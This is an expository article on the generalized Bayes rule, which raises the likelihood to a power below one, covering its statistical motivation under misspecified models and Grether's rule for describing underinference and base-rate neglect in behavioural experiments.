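# The generalized Bayes rule: updating with the likelihood raised to a power below one

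## Background: Bayes' rule, evidence and models that are wrong

The generalized Bayes rule is a formula for revising beliefs when evidence comes in. It differs from the standard formula, Bayes' rule, only by raising the likelihood, the term through which the evidence enters, to a power. The power is usually below one, so each observation changes beliefs less than it would under Bayes' rule. Behavioural economists observe this pattern in people's judgments and generally treat it as a mistake. Since 2011, the Dutch statistician Peter Grünwald and other statisticians have recommended a power below one for problems in which every hypothesis under consideration may be wrong.

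### Bayes' rule and its odds form

Consider someone who weighs several hypotheses about how some data arise. Each hypothesis θ starts with a probability, its prior, and the priors sum to one. Each hypothesis also gives a probability to every possible observation x. Once x has occurred, that probability, p(x | θ), is the likelihood of θ. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the products so that they sum to one again:

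posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × p(x | θ) ÷ [sum of prior(θ′) × p(x | θ′) over all hypotheses θ′]

The posterior is the new belief, and it serves as the prior for the next observation. This is standard Bayesian updating, in which the likelihood has full weight (a power of one).

Under one hypothesis, a coin lands heads with probability 3/4, and under another, with probability 1/4. Each hypothesis has a prior of 1/2. If the first toss is heads, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 3/8 and 1/8, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives posteriors of 3/4 and 1/4.

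The divisor is the same for every hypothesis, so it drops out when one compares two of them. What remains is the odds form of the rule:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For the coin it is 3 after heads and 1/3 after tails. Each head therefore multiplies the odds by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so seven heads and three tails leave them at 3⁷/3³, or 81 to 1, in favour of the first hypothesis.

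Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, go up by ln 3, about 1.10, with every head and down by the same amount with every tail. This is a convenient way to think about evidence, since each independent observation adds its own amount to a running total. If the observations are not independent but are really one observation copied ten times, the total is ten times too large.

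### When no hypothesis is true

Now suppose that the coin's true probability of heads is 2/3. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) uses this case, with the same two hypotheses of 3/4 and 1/4. It is a small example of a misspecified model, which is a set of hypotheses that does not include the true process generating the data.

In the coin example a number is slightly off, but often the error is in the structure that all the hypotheses share. Bervoets and colleagues also describe a person who believes that diet and sleep are independent causes of health, when diet actually affects sleep too. However that person adjusts the probabilities in the model, they will never arrive at the truth, because no version of the model allows diet and sleep to be correlated.

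Bayes' rule cannot add a hypothesis to the list, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero always has a posterior of zero. If every hypothesis on the list is wrong, the best one can do is find the least bad, which requires a measure of how bad each one is. The usual measure is logarithmic loss, which is −ln p for a forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened. The loss is small for a confident correct forecast and large for a confident wrong one.

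The KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the average extra logarithmic loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. Writing p*(x) for the true probability of x, the divergence of hypothesis θ from the truth is

KL(θ) = sum over x of p*(x) × ln [p*(x) ÷ p(x | θ)]

The KL-best hypothesis is the one in the model for which this number is smallest. For the coin the arithmetic is short:

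| Probability of heads | Loss on heads | Loss on tails | Average loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (the truth) | 0.405 | 1.099 | 0.637 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.288 | 1.386 | 0.654 | 0.017 |
| 1/4 | 1.386 | 0.288 | 1.020 | 0.384 |

So the hypothesis of 3/4 is KL-best by a wide margin, and it is false. Standard Bayes nevertheless ends up nearly certain of it. Heads outnumber tails by one toss in three on average, so the log odds grow by about 0.37 per toss, which is also the gap between the two hypotheses' average losses. Twenty heads in thirty tosses produce odds of 59,049 to 1. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that this is the general pattern in simple settings: as Bervoets and colleagues recount, the posterior settles on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence. (Richer models need stronger conditions for this, and it can fail to happen at any realistic sample size.)

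Comparing 3/4 with 1/4 does not reveal that both are wrong. If 2/3 had been on the list, a thousand tosses would on average have raised its log odds against 3/4 by 17.4, a factor of about 35 million in the odds. Without 2/3 on the list, the data still contain this evidence against 3/4, but no listed rival gains probability from it.

A less certain person would do better with this coin, because a mixture of false hypotheses can predict better than any of them alone. Someone who gave the first hypothesis probability 5/6 and the second 1/6 would forecast heads with probability 5/6 × 3/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 2/3.

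The KL-best hypothesis is best for logarithmic loss, so it may not be the right one for someone who cares about another kind of error. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) point out in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that in ordinary linear regression it also has the smallest average squared error of any hypothesis in the model, and that its noise variance equals its actual average squared error. In that case, finding it is a sensible goal even for someone who knows that the model is wrong.

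### The generalized rule and its names

The generalized Bayes rule adds one number, the likelihood exponent η:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × p(x | θ)^η

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products still need rescaling. An exponent η of one gives the standard Bayes' rule, and an exponent of zero leaves the prior unchanged whatever the data. Each observation shifts the log-odds by η times the usual amount.

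The exponent goes on the likelihood of each hypothesis, before any averaging. This matters when hypotheses come in families, such as all regression equations with three variables. Grünwald and van Ommen warn in the longer 2014 version of their paper that raising a whole family's average likelihood to the power η generally gives a different answer.

The rule has many names, mostly because several groups arrived at it independently. Statisticians usually call η the learning rate. They call the likelihood raised to the power η a tempered likelihood, and the resulting belief a power posterior, fractional posterior or generalized posterior. "Gibbs posterior" and "generalized Bayes" can also refer to a wider class of updates. The likelihood to the power η equals e raised to −η times the logarithmic loss, and the wider class allows other losses, such as squared error, in place of the logarithmic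 one. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, argue that this is a valid way to update beliefs about a quantity connected to the data only through a loss, with the ordinary likelihood as a special case. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) likewise treats power posteriors as a subset of the methods built on general losses. Economists and statisticians share the narrower sense, a likelihood raised to a power.

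### Where the exponent came from

People first used the exponent for purposes other than coping with wrong models. One source is the theory of prediction with expert advice, which makes no assumption about how the data arise. In *Aggregating strategies* (1990), Vladimir Vovk combined a pool of strategies into one whose total loss is not much larger than that of the best strategy in the pool, whatever happens. *Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies* (Vovk, 1999) describes the mechanism. Each strategy has a weight, and after a loss of l the algorithm multiplies that weight by β^l, where β is a constant between 0 and 1. If a wrong guess counts as a loss of 1 and β is 1/e, one mistake cuts a weight from 1 to 0.37. Vovk called β the exponential learning rate, since it determines how fast the algorithm learns.

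When the loss is logarithmic, the weights follow the generalized Bayes rule with η = ln(1/β), because multiplying a weight by β^(−ln p) is the same as multiplying it by p^(ln(1/β)). At β = 1/e, the exponent is one and the algorithm is standard Bayes.

In *Minimum complexity density estimation* (1991), Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover arrived at the exponent through data compression. They studied the principle that the best hypothesis gives the shortest total description. The total length is the length needed to state the hypothesis, ln(1/prior), plus the length needed to state the data using it, ln(1/likelihood). In a modified version, they multiplied the first length by a constant λ greater than one, which penalizes elaborate hypotheses more heavily. Dividing the sum by λ does not change which hypothesis minimizes it, so the modified method picks the hypothesis with the largest prior × likelihood^(1/λ),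 where the exponent 1/λ is below one. Their main convergence theorems hold for any such exponent, but they needed further assumptions for an exponent of exactly one.

Zhang (2006), in *From ε-Entropy to KL-Entropy*, gives an example of what can go wrong when the power is one. The data are n draws from a very large set of equally likely values. The true hypothesis, that all values are equally likely, has a prior of 1/4. The remaining 3/4 is split equally among 2^n rivals, each of which spreads its probability evenly over a randomly chosen half of the values. One draw from outside a rival's half eliminates it, so each rival has about a 1 in 2^n chance of surviving all n draws. But there are 2^n rivals, so about one survives on average. Because a survivor spreads its probability over half as many values, its likelihood is 2^n times that of the truth. Its prior is smaller than the truth's by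 a factor of 2^n/3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 1 in favor of the false hypothesis. Zhang proved that Barron and Cover's unmodified method picks a false hypothesis here with probability at least 39 percent, however large n is, and noted that the example also works against standard Bayes.

An exponent of 1/2 would reduce the survivor's advantage from 2^n to 2^(n/2). With 20 draws, its odds relative to the truth would fall from 3 to about 0.003. Similarly, Zhang's general result for exponents below one shows that how fast the generalized posterior concentrates near the truth depends only on how much prior probability lies near it. For standard Bayes, one also has to limit the size and variety of the set of hypotheses, since a large enough set will contain some that fit by luck. The example is artificial because it needs a new and larger set of rivals for every sample size, but it shows a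 real gap in what one can prove for standard Bayes.

Walker and Hjort (2001), in *On Bayesian consistency*, studied the same problem of when a posterior converges to the truth. They described their posteriors as coming from a data-dependent prior and called them pseudoposteriors. The description fits the generalized rule exactly, because dividing the prior by the likelihood to the power 1 − η and then applying standard Bayes leaves the likelihood to the power η. In a 2014 seminar abstract, Ryan Martin said that any fractional power avoids all the known non-trivial examples of inconsistency.

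In most of this work the true process was in the model, or close to it, and the exponent made a proof possible, but Grünwald's *Safe Learning* (2011) first connected the exponent with misspecification. Standard Bayes can perform poorly if the model is wrong, so *The Safe Bayesian* (2012) introduced a method, later known as SafeBayes, for choosing η from the data. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019), by de Heide and colleagues, described the models this method is meant for as "wrong but useful".

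### An error in one field, a remedy in another

Economists know the same formula as a special case of Grether's rule, which puts one exponent on the likelihood ratio and another on the prior odds. They use it to measure how far people depart from standard Bayes, and Bervoets and colleagues note that such departures are usually called "biases, errors, or fallacies". When the exponent on the likelihood ratio is below one, the person underreacts, moving the odds less than standard Bayes would on the same evidence.

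In the experiments where people update less than Bayes' rule prescribes, it is reasonable to call this an error. A typical experimenter fills two urns with known proportions of coloured balls, picks one at random, draws balls from it and asks the participant which urn it is. One of the two hypotheses is true, and the participant knows both likelihoods exactly. Arnold Zellner proved in 1988 that standard Bayes uses all the information in the prior and the model. A participant who updates less therefore leaves some of that information unused.

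A statistician who fits a regression to medical records chooses the likelihoods herself, often for convenience. If she gives them full weight, she trusts them as much as if an experimenter had vouched for them, and if the model is wrong, its errors enter her conclusions along with its information. Holmes and Walker, in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (2017), warn that too large an exponent understates the remaining uncertainty and too small a one overstates it.

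The two fields therefore agree about the arithmetic but differ over whether to believe the likelihood. Not every wrong model calls for a smaller exponent. In the coin example, an exponent of 1/2 halves how fast the log odds grow, but the person still ends up certain of 3/4. Grünwald and van Ommen distinguish benign misspecification, which standard Bayes handles, from a bad kind, in which it goes badly wrong. They propose a smaller exponent for the bad kind.

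## What an exponent on the likelihood does to a belief

Whatever the reason for choosing a smaller exponent, its effect on a belief is a matter of arithmetic. For two hypotheses A and B, the odds form of the generalized Bayes rule is

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^η × prior odds

Taking logarithms brings the exponent down in front:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + η × log likelihood ratio

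Each piece of evidence therefore adds η times its usual amount, while the prior log odds enter at full weight.

### Three signals that agree

Suppose that a sensor reports which of two hypotheses is true, and that it is right 80 percent of the time whichever one that is. A report in favour of A is then four times as probable if A is true (0.8 against 0.2), so its likelihood ratio is 4. At an exponent of 0.5 the ratio becomes the square root of 4, which is 2. Starting from even odds, the beliefs develop like this:

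| Signals for A | Odds on A, η = 1 | Probability of A, η = 1 | Odds on A, η = 0.5 | Probability of A, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 | 2 to 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.941 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 | 8 to 1 | 0.889 |
| 6 | 4,096 to 1 | 0.9998 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 |

After three signals, the two probabilities of A are 0.985 and 0.889. The difference is clearer in the probability that A is false, which is 1.5 percent in one case and 11 percent in the other. That gap matters a great deal to anyone who has to insure against A being false.

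An observation that favours A over B under standard Bayes also favours A over B at every η above zero, because a likelihood ratio above one stays above one when raised to any positive power. So if all hypotheses start out equally probable, the same one ends up most probable at every positive exponent.

When the priors are unequal, people with different exponents can disagree about which hypothesis is more probable. Someone who starts at 16 to 1 against A and then receives three signals for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, ends at 64/16 under standard Bayes, or 4 to 1 in favour of A. With η = 0.5 they end at 8/16, or 2 to 1 against. Getting from 16 to 1 against to even odds takes two signals under standard Bayes, four at an exponent of 0.5 and eight at 0.25. In general, overturning a prior takes 1/η times as much evidence as under standard Bayes. A carelessly chosen prior therefore does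 more harm when the exponent is smaller, because its influence lasts longer.

### The same data, counted as fewer

Suppose a coin's probability of heads, p, could be anything between 0 and 1. The likelihood of h heads and t tails is p^h × (1 − p)^t, and raising it to the power η gives p^(ηh) × (1 − p)^(ηt). Eight heads and two tails at η = 0.5 therefore have the same effect as four heads and one tail under standard Bayes.

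With a uniform prior, the posterior for p is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Standard Bayes gives Beta(9, 3) for these ten tosses, and the exponent of 0.5 gives Beta(5, 2). Both peak at 0.8, the observed share of heads. Beta(5, 2) is wider, with a standard deviation of 0.16 instead of 0.12, and its mean is 0.71 instead of 0.75, a little closer to the prior mean of 0.5.

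Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, describe the power posterior as changing the sample size from n to n times the exponent. They show that this description is exact for exponential families, which include the binomial, Poisson and normal distributions. In these models a few totals summarize the data, and the exponent multiplies both the totals and the number of observations.

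Counting ten tosses as five is different from discarding five. Keeping five of the ten at random would give four heads and one tail only 56 percent of the time, and otherwise five heads or three. The generalized rule uses every toss at half weight, so the posterior peaks where it would with the full data at full weight, but it is as wide as one from a smaller sample.

Miller and Dunson illustrate the effect with a test of whether a success rate is exactly one half. They give that hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2 and spread the rest evenly over all other rates. The true rate is one half, but recording errors push the observed share of successes to 51 percent. To tolerate errors of about two percentage points, they use the exponent 1/(1 + n/1250), where n is the number of trials. With 100,000 trials the exponent is 1/81, so the data count as about 1,235 trials. By their formulas, standard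 Bayes then gives the true hypothesis a probability of about one in two million, while the power posterior gives it 0.96. If the observed share were 56 percent, well outside the tolerance, the power posterior would also reject a rate of one half, giving it a probability of about 0.004.

### When it amounts to assuming noisier signals

There is another natural way to read the exponent. Perhaps a person who uses η = 0.5 is a standard Bayesian who thinks the signals are less reliable than advertised. For the sensor this is exactly right. After one report the odds are 2 to 1, which is what standard Bayes gives for a sensor that is right two times in three. Yijie Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, gives the general formula for a binary outcome: an accuracy of θ becomes

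θ^η ÷ [θ^η + (1 − θ)^η]

For a measurement x of a true value μ, with Gaussian noise of known variance σ², the likelihood is proportional to e raised to −(x − μ)²/(2σ²). Raising the likelihood to the power η multiplies that exponent by η, which has the same effect as replacing σ² with σ²/η. This identity also appears in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026).

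Suppose someone expects an object to weigh 100 grams, with a variance of 4, and a scale with a noise variance of 4 shows 106. Standard Bayes weights the expectation and the reading equally and estimates 103. At η = 0.5, the noise variance is effectively 8, so the reading gets a third of the weight instead of half, and the estimate is 102. The variance of the estimate rises from 2 to about 2.7. The exponent halves the strength of the evidence, but the estimate still moves two thirds as far as before, because the prior also limits the move.

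The equivalence fails if the noise variance is unknown, as it usually is in regression. In the Gaussian density, σ also appears in the factor in front of the exponential, which makes the density integrate to one. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that η and 1/σ² are interchangeable in the exponential but not in that factor. As a result, lowering η leaves a person less sure of the noise variance but doesn't change the value that best fits the data.

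The general difficulty is that the powered likelihoods of the possible outcomes don't add up to one. The square roots of the probabilities of heads and tails, for example, add up to more than one, and the total can differ between hypotheses. Take three coins with probabilities of heads of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, equally probable at the start. The square roots sum to 1.41 for the fair coin and 1.26 for each of the others. After one toss that lands heads, the generalized rule with η = 0.5 gives the three coins probabilities of 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48. After tails it gives 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. The fair coin's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.36 whichever way the toss lands.

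A standard Bayesian could not update this way. Under Bayes' rule, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable the person considers each outcome, equals the prior, so a hypothesis that gains from heads must lose from tails. So no reinterpretation of the signals, such as treating them as noisier, can reproduce these beliefs from the same prior.

Yijie Zhang avoids the problem by changing the prior too. He divides each hypothesis's powered likelihood by its total, which makes it a proper likelihood, and multiplies the prior by the same total. The three coins now have probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and each planned toss multiplies the prior odds of the fair coin against either of the others by 1.12, or by 3.05 for ten tosses. Zhang concludes that tempered posteriors are proper Bayesian posteriors. This is formally correct, but the prior favours the fair coin more strongly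 when more tosses are planned, which makes it hard to understand as anyone's opinion about the coin.

If the prior has to stay fixed, the exact condition comes from McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* The powered likelihood must equal some genuine likelihood times a factor that depends only on the data. They also derive a simpler check, that the powered likelihoods must have the same total under every hypothesis, but this check is too strict. With only two hypotheses a suitable factor always exists, even when the totals differ. For the coins with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, standard Bayes with probabilities of 0.618 and 0.829 gives the same odds after any sequence of tosses as the generalized rule with η = 0.5. With three or more hypotheses there may be no such factor, as the example of the three coins shows. (Grünwald and van Ommen use a different equivalence,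 in which the true distribution enters the reweighted model.)

### In what sense the rule underreacts

The fair coin's steady rise also raises a question about the word "underreaction". If standard Bayes leaves a probability where it was and the generalized rule moves it, the generalized rule has reacted more. The effect can be larger, and it can even reverse the direction of change. Consider three equally probable hypotheses and an observation to which they gave probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.01:

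| Exponent η | First hypothesis | Middle hypothesis | Last hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the prior) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.464 | 0.390 | 0.147 |
| 0.5 | 0.553 | 0.391 | 0.055 |
| 0.75 | 0.615 | 0.366 | 0.019 |
| 1 (standard Bayes) | 0.662 | 0.331 | 0.007 |

Standard Bayes lowers the probability of the middle hypothesis slightly, from 0.333 to 0.331, while an exponent of 0.5 raises it to 0.391. The odds between each pair of hypotheses still follow the log odds formula. The odds of the first hypothesis against the middle one are 2 to 1 under standard Bayes and 1.41 to 1 at η = 0.5. The odds of the middle one against the last are 50 to 1 under standard Bayes and 7.1 to 1 at η = 0.5.

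For any two hypotheses, the log odds move in the same direction as under standard Bayes, but η times as far. If there are only two hypotheses, each one's probability also moves in the same direction as under standard Bayes and less far, so the distinction between odds and single probabilities does not come up in an experiment with two urns. With three or more hypotheses, a single probability may move farther than under standard Bayes, or in the opposite direction.

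A formula from Cripps (2019), in *Divisible Updating*, makes it easier to see where the extra probability comes from. The generalized posterior is a geometric average of the prior and the standard posterior:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ)^(1−η) × standard posterior(θ)^η

At η = 0.5 this means multiplying the two probabilities and taking the square root. The results for the three hypotheses are 0.470, 0.332 and 0.047. They add up to 0.849, so each must increase by about 18 percent to make the total one. The middle hypothesis's probability had hardly changed before this step, and the rescaling raises it to 0.391.

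In general, a small increase in η raises a hypothesis's probability if its log likelihood is above the average across all hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities, and lowers it if it is below. The log likelihood of the best-fitting hypothesis is never below this average, so lowering η can only reduce that hypothesis's probability, and by the same reasoning it can only raise the probability of the worst-fitting one. As η increases, better-fitting hypotheses gain probability and raise the average, so a hypothesis in between may start above the average and later fall below it. In the example, the middle hypothesis crosses the average when η is about 0.38, where its probability peaks at 0.396.

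Bervoets and colleagues therefore say only that the generalized rule captures "some form of underreaction". It underreacts on a logarithmic scale, whereas a rule that averages the old belief with the standard posterior underreacts on a linear one. They know of no criterion derived from basic principles for ranking updating rules by how strongly the rules respond to information. With an exponent of 0.5, belief in the middle hypothesis rises from 0.333 to 0.391, and someone who updated this way could appear to have misread the evidence.

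### A trade-off between the prior and the data

So far the exponent has been a correction to a formula. Strzalecki (2024), in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, derives the same rule from an optimization problem, in which a person chooses a new belief q and wants two things from it. It should stay close to the prior, and it should give high probability to hypotheses that fit the data. The person minimizes

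KL divergence of q from the prior − η × [sum of q(θ) × ln p(x | θ) over all hypotheses θ]

The first term is zero when the belief does not change. The sum in the second term is the average log likelihood under the new belief, and η is its weight. If only the first term counted, the best choice would be to keep the prior, and if only the second did, it would be to put all probability on the hypotheses with the highest likelihood, as in maximum likelihood. With both terms, the unique solution is the generalized posterior with exponent η, which is the standard Bayes posterior when the terms have equal weight.

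The two terms combine into a single quantity to minimize, the sum over θ of q(θ) × ln [q(θ) ÷ (prior(θ) × p(x | θ)^η)]. Apart from a constant that does not depend on q, this is the KL divergence of q from the generalized posterior, which is smallest when q equals that posterior.

In the sensor example, after three signals for A, moving the probability of A from 8/9 to 64/65 raises the average log likelihood by 0.398 and the divergence from the prior by 0.269. At full weight the move is worthwhile because the gain exceeds the added divergence. At half weight the gain counts for only 0.199, so the person does better to stay at 8/9.

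Strzalecki interprets η as the person's confidence in the model. Someone with full confidence sets it to one, and someone who suspects that the likelihoods are wrong may want a lower value. The mathematics does not require this interpretation, since the same η could describe a person who is simply slow to change their mind. (In Strzalecki's account, a further taste for certain or uncertain beliefs puts an exponent on the prior as well.)

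McAlinn and Takanashi give a reason for using the KL divergence as the penalty, rather than some other measure of distance, based on unrelated problems. Someone updating beliefs about the weather and about a chess match should reach the same conclusions whether they handle the two together or one at a time. This requires the penalty for the combined problem to be the sum of the separate penalties. McAlinn and Takanashi prove that only the KL divergence and its multiples have this property among the f-divergences, a broad family of measures that compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities.

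### Order and grouping

Evidence enters the log odds formula as a sum, so with a constant exponent, a person reaches the same belief whatever the order of the observations. They also reach the same belief whether they update after every observation or once at the end, because the posterior from each step enters the next one at full weight and the earlier evidence is not discounted again.

The same holds for a single observation that arrives in pieces. Someone may first hear that a die landed on an even number and then that the number was six. Under each hypothesis about the die, the probability of an even number times the probability of a six given an even number equals the probability of a six. The two sides remain equal when each probability is raised to the power η. The same is true of observations that depend on one another, provided each likelihood is conditional on the earlier observations.

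Cripps calls this property divisibility and argues that a sensible updating rule should have it. One of his reasons is that signals that cancel out should leave a belief unchanged. A report for A followed by a report for B, from the sensor that is right 80 percent of the time, has a probability of 0.16 under both hypotheses, so the pair is not evidence for either one. Under the generalized rule with η = 0.5, the odds double and then halve, returning to where they started. Someone who instead moves halfway from the old probability to the standard Bayesian one goes from 0.5 to 0.65 and then to 0.48, ending up with a slight preference for B.

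Cripps also proves a converse. If a person weakens evidence by applying an increasing function to each likelihood before using Bayes' rule, then under his conditions, which include divisibility, that function must be a power. The intuition is that transforming the product of two likelihoods must have the same effect as transforming each and then multiplying, and among increasing functions only powers do this. This is a good argument for an exponent over other ways of weakening a likelihood, but it does not favour any particular value, and exponents above one also satisfy the conditions.

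All of this depends on the exponent staying the same. If a person uses an exponent of 1 for the first report and 0.5 for the second, a report for A followed by one for B leaves the odds at 2 to 1 for A, and the opposite order leaves them at 2 to 1 for B. The exponent can safely differ between sources, for example by being lower for a less trusted sensor, because each report then keeps the same exponent wherever it comes in the sequence.

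When the exponent depends on the total amount of data, a person cannot use the old posterior as the new prior. In Miller and Dunson's coin example, the exponent is 1/2 after 1,250 trials and 1/3 after 2,500. When the second batch arrives, the person must reweight the first batch too, and so has to start again from the original prior. The second 1,250 trials raise the effective sample size only from 625 to 833.

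## Grether's rule: separate exponents for evidence and prior

The generalized Bayes rule weakens the evidence and leaves the prior at full weight. People can misjudge the weight of either one, so behavioural economists describe their beliefs with two exponents:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

In logarithms the exponents become multipliers:

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

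This is Grether's rule, after the economist David Grether. It reduces to standard Bayes when c and d are both one, and to the generalized Bayes rule when d is one and c is η. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, uses the rule to organize several decades of experiments. He treats c and d as descriptions of how people answered a particular kind of problem, since both vary from one kind to another.

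### What the two exponents do

When c is below one, a person draws too little from the evidence, which Benjamin calls underinference, and when c is above one, the person draws too much, which is overinference. A d below one is base-rate neglect. A base rate is the share of a population that has some property, and in many experiments it serves as the prior. A d above one has no accepted name, because experimenters rarely find it.

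*An Information-Theoretic Foundation for the Weighted Updating Model* (Zinn, 2018) interprets both exponents the same way. An exponent below one flattens a distribution and raises its entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, while an exponent above one does the opposite. So a person with a low d treats the prior as less informative than it is, and a person with a low c does the same with the evidence.

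An example from Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid's *Inertial Updating* (2023) has a state that is high with probability 5/8 and low otherwise, and a signal that matches the state three times in five. The prior odds are 5 to 3 in favour of high, and the likelihood ratio is 1.5 in favour of whichever state the signal indicates. Different exponents give these probabilities for the high state:

| Rule | c | d | After a "high" signal | After a "low" signal |
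|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayes | 1 | 1 | 0.714 | 0.526 |
| Generalized Bayes | 0.8 | 1 | 0.697 | 0.546 |
| Base-rate neglect only | 1 | 0.8 | 0.693 | 0.501 |
| Underinference and base-rate neglect | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.676 | 0.521 |
| Overinference and base-rate neglect | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.726 | 0.460 |
| Prior given too much weight | 1 | 1.2 | 0.735 | 0.552 |

Lowering c keeps the belief closer to the prior of 0.625, whichever signal arrives. Lowering d reduces the probability of the high state after either signal, because the high state had the larger prior. When both exponents are 0.8, the two errors add up after a "high" signal and nearly cancel after a "low" one.

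Overinference and base-rate neglect can also occur together in real data. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) reports an average c of about 2.2 and an average d of about 0.68.

### Why the ratio of c to d is not enough

The sizes of c and d matter, not only their ratio. If a person's c and d are both 0.5, the relative weight of evidence and prior is right, but the posterior odds are the square root of the correct ones. With prior odds of 9 to 1 and a likelihood ratio of 4, the correct odds are 36 to 1, or 97 percent, and this person arrives at 6 to 1, or 86 percent. They started at 90 percent, so evidence in favour of the hypothesis has made them less sure of it. Both exponents can be below one at once, so findings of underinference do not conflict with findings of base-rate neglect, as Benjamin points out.

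An experimenter can isolate c by making the hypotheses equally probable at the start. The prior odds are then one, and one raised to any power is one, so d has no effect. The experimenter can isolate d by showing people an observation that is equally probable under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is then one, so any change in belief comes from d.

Outside these cases, a researcher who ignores one exponent will misjudge the other, as Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) warn in *Base-Rate Neglect*. Suppose that c is 0.8, d is 0.6, and the prior and the evidence are equally strong. If the prior and the evidence point in opposite directions, the log posterior odds are 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 times the log likelihood ratio. A researcher who assumes that d is one would infer that c is 1.2 and report overinference. If they point in the same direction, the multiple is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and the same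 researcher would infer that c is 0.4, half its true value.

### Grether's experiment

In the early 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people judge probabilities by representativeness, or how closely the evidence resembles each hypothesis. Base rates don't affect resemblance, so people who judge this way would ignore them. Much of the support for this claim came from hypothetical questions. In *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, Grether (1980) pointed out flaws in this evidence and designed an experiment to avoid them.

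In the design Benjamin describes, a sample came from one of two sources, A or B. Each draw gave the result "a" with probability 2/3 if the source was A and 1/2 if it was B. Participants knew the prior probability of A, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 depending on the condition. They saw six draws and guessed which source had produced them, and in some conditions a correct guess earned a bonus.

With six draws, someone who judges by resemblance can choose the less probable answer. Four a's in six match A's rate, but the likelihood ratio in favour of A is only 1.4. If the prior probability of A is 1/3, the posterior is 41 percent, and B is the better guess. Three a's in six match B's rate, but if the prior probability of A is 2/3, A is still more probable, at 58 percent.

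Grether analysed the guesses with a regression based on the logarithmic form of the rule:

log posterior odds = constant + c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds + adjustments for exact matches + error

The adjustments allow for an extra pull towards A when the sample matches A's rate, and towards B when it matches B's. Grether had people's guesses rather than their stated probabilities, so he fitted a logistic regression, in which the right-hand side determines how likely a person is to guess A. The size of its coefficients also depends on how consistently people guess, so one can compare the weight on the evidence with the weight on the prior but cannot estimate c and d themselves. Later experimenters usually asked for probabilities, which removes this problem.

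The results confirmed the psychologists' predictions for participants who were inexperienced or had no financial incentive. For the others, Grether called the evidence "less clear". Exact matches also generally had the predicted extra influence, but Grether found much weaker signs of it in the later experiments reported in *Testing Bayes Rule and the Representativeness Heuristic* (Grether, 1992). Most participants in those experiments behaved reasonably with or without incentives. But three times as many answers were nonsensical or incoherent without them, which is another reason to pay participants.

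### How much people neglect base rates

Kahneman and Tversky's best-known demonstration can be analyzed without knowing the likelihoods. Participants read a description of a man called Jack and estimated the probability that he was an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the description came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that it came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The description is equally strong evidence in both groups, so the odds that Jack is an engineer should be 5.4 times higher in the first group. Benjamin and colleagues recount that the answers, averaged over Jack and four similar descriptions, were 55 and 50 percent, so the odds differed by a factor of only 1.2. Under Grether's rule, this implies a d of about 0.12.

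In another version, participants who received no description gave the base rates. They understood these numbers and neglected them only when they also had a description to consider. Even a message with no information can have this effect. Benjamin describes a 1977 experiment in which Troutman and Shanteau drew beads from one of two boxes. After two beads, participants gave one box an average probability of 69.9 percent. The experimenters then drew a "sample" of no beads and asked again, and the average fell to 66.9 percent, which corresponds to a d of about 0.84. Experiments with uninformative descriptions have given less consistent results, and in several of them people kept to the base rates.

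The exponent on the prior also depends on how relevant the base rate seems. In a common problem, 85 percent of a city's cabs are blue and 15 percent are green, and a witness who is right 80 percent of the time says that the cab in an accident was green. The correct probability that it was green is 41 percent. When Maya Bar-Hillel posed the problem in 1980, the most common answer was 80 percent, which is what the rule gives when c is one and d is zero. Tversky and Kahneman kept the arithmetic the same but told people that 85 percent of the city's cab *accidents* involved blue cabs. The base rate then seemed to be about accidents, and far fewer people neglected it.

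Someone who neglects the base rate may do better without the witness. A person who always bets on blue is right 85 percent of the time, while one who always bets with the witness is right 80 percent of the time. With c at one, a person whose d is below about 0.8 always sides with the witness. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) proves more generally that under Grether's rule, and almost any other rule that systematically distorts the standard posterior, a person can be better off with the less informative of two sources.

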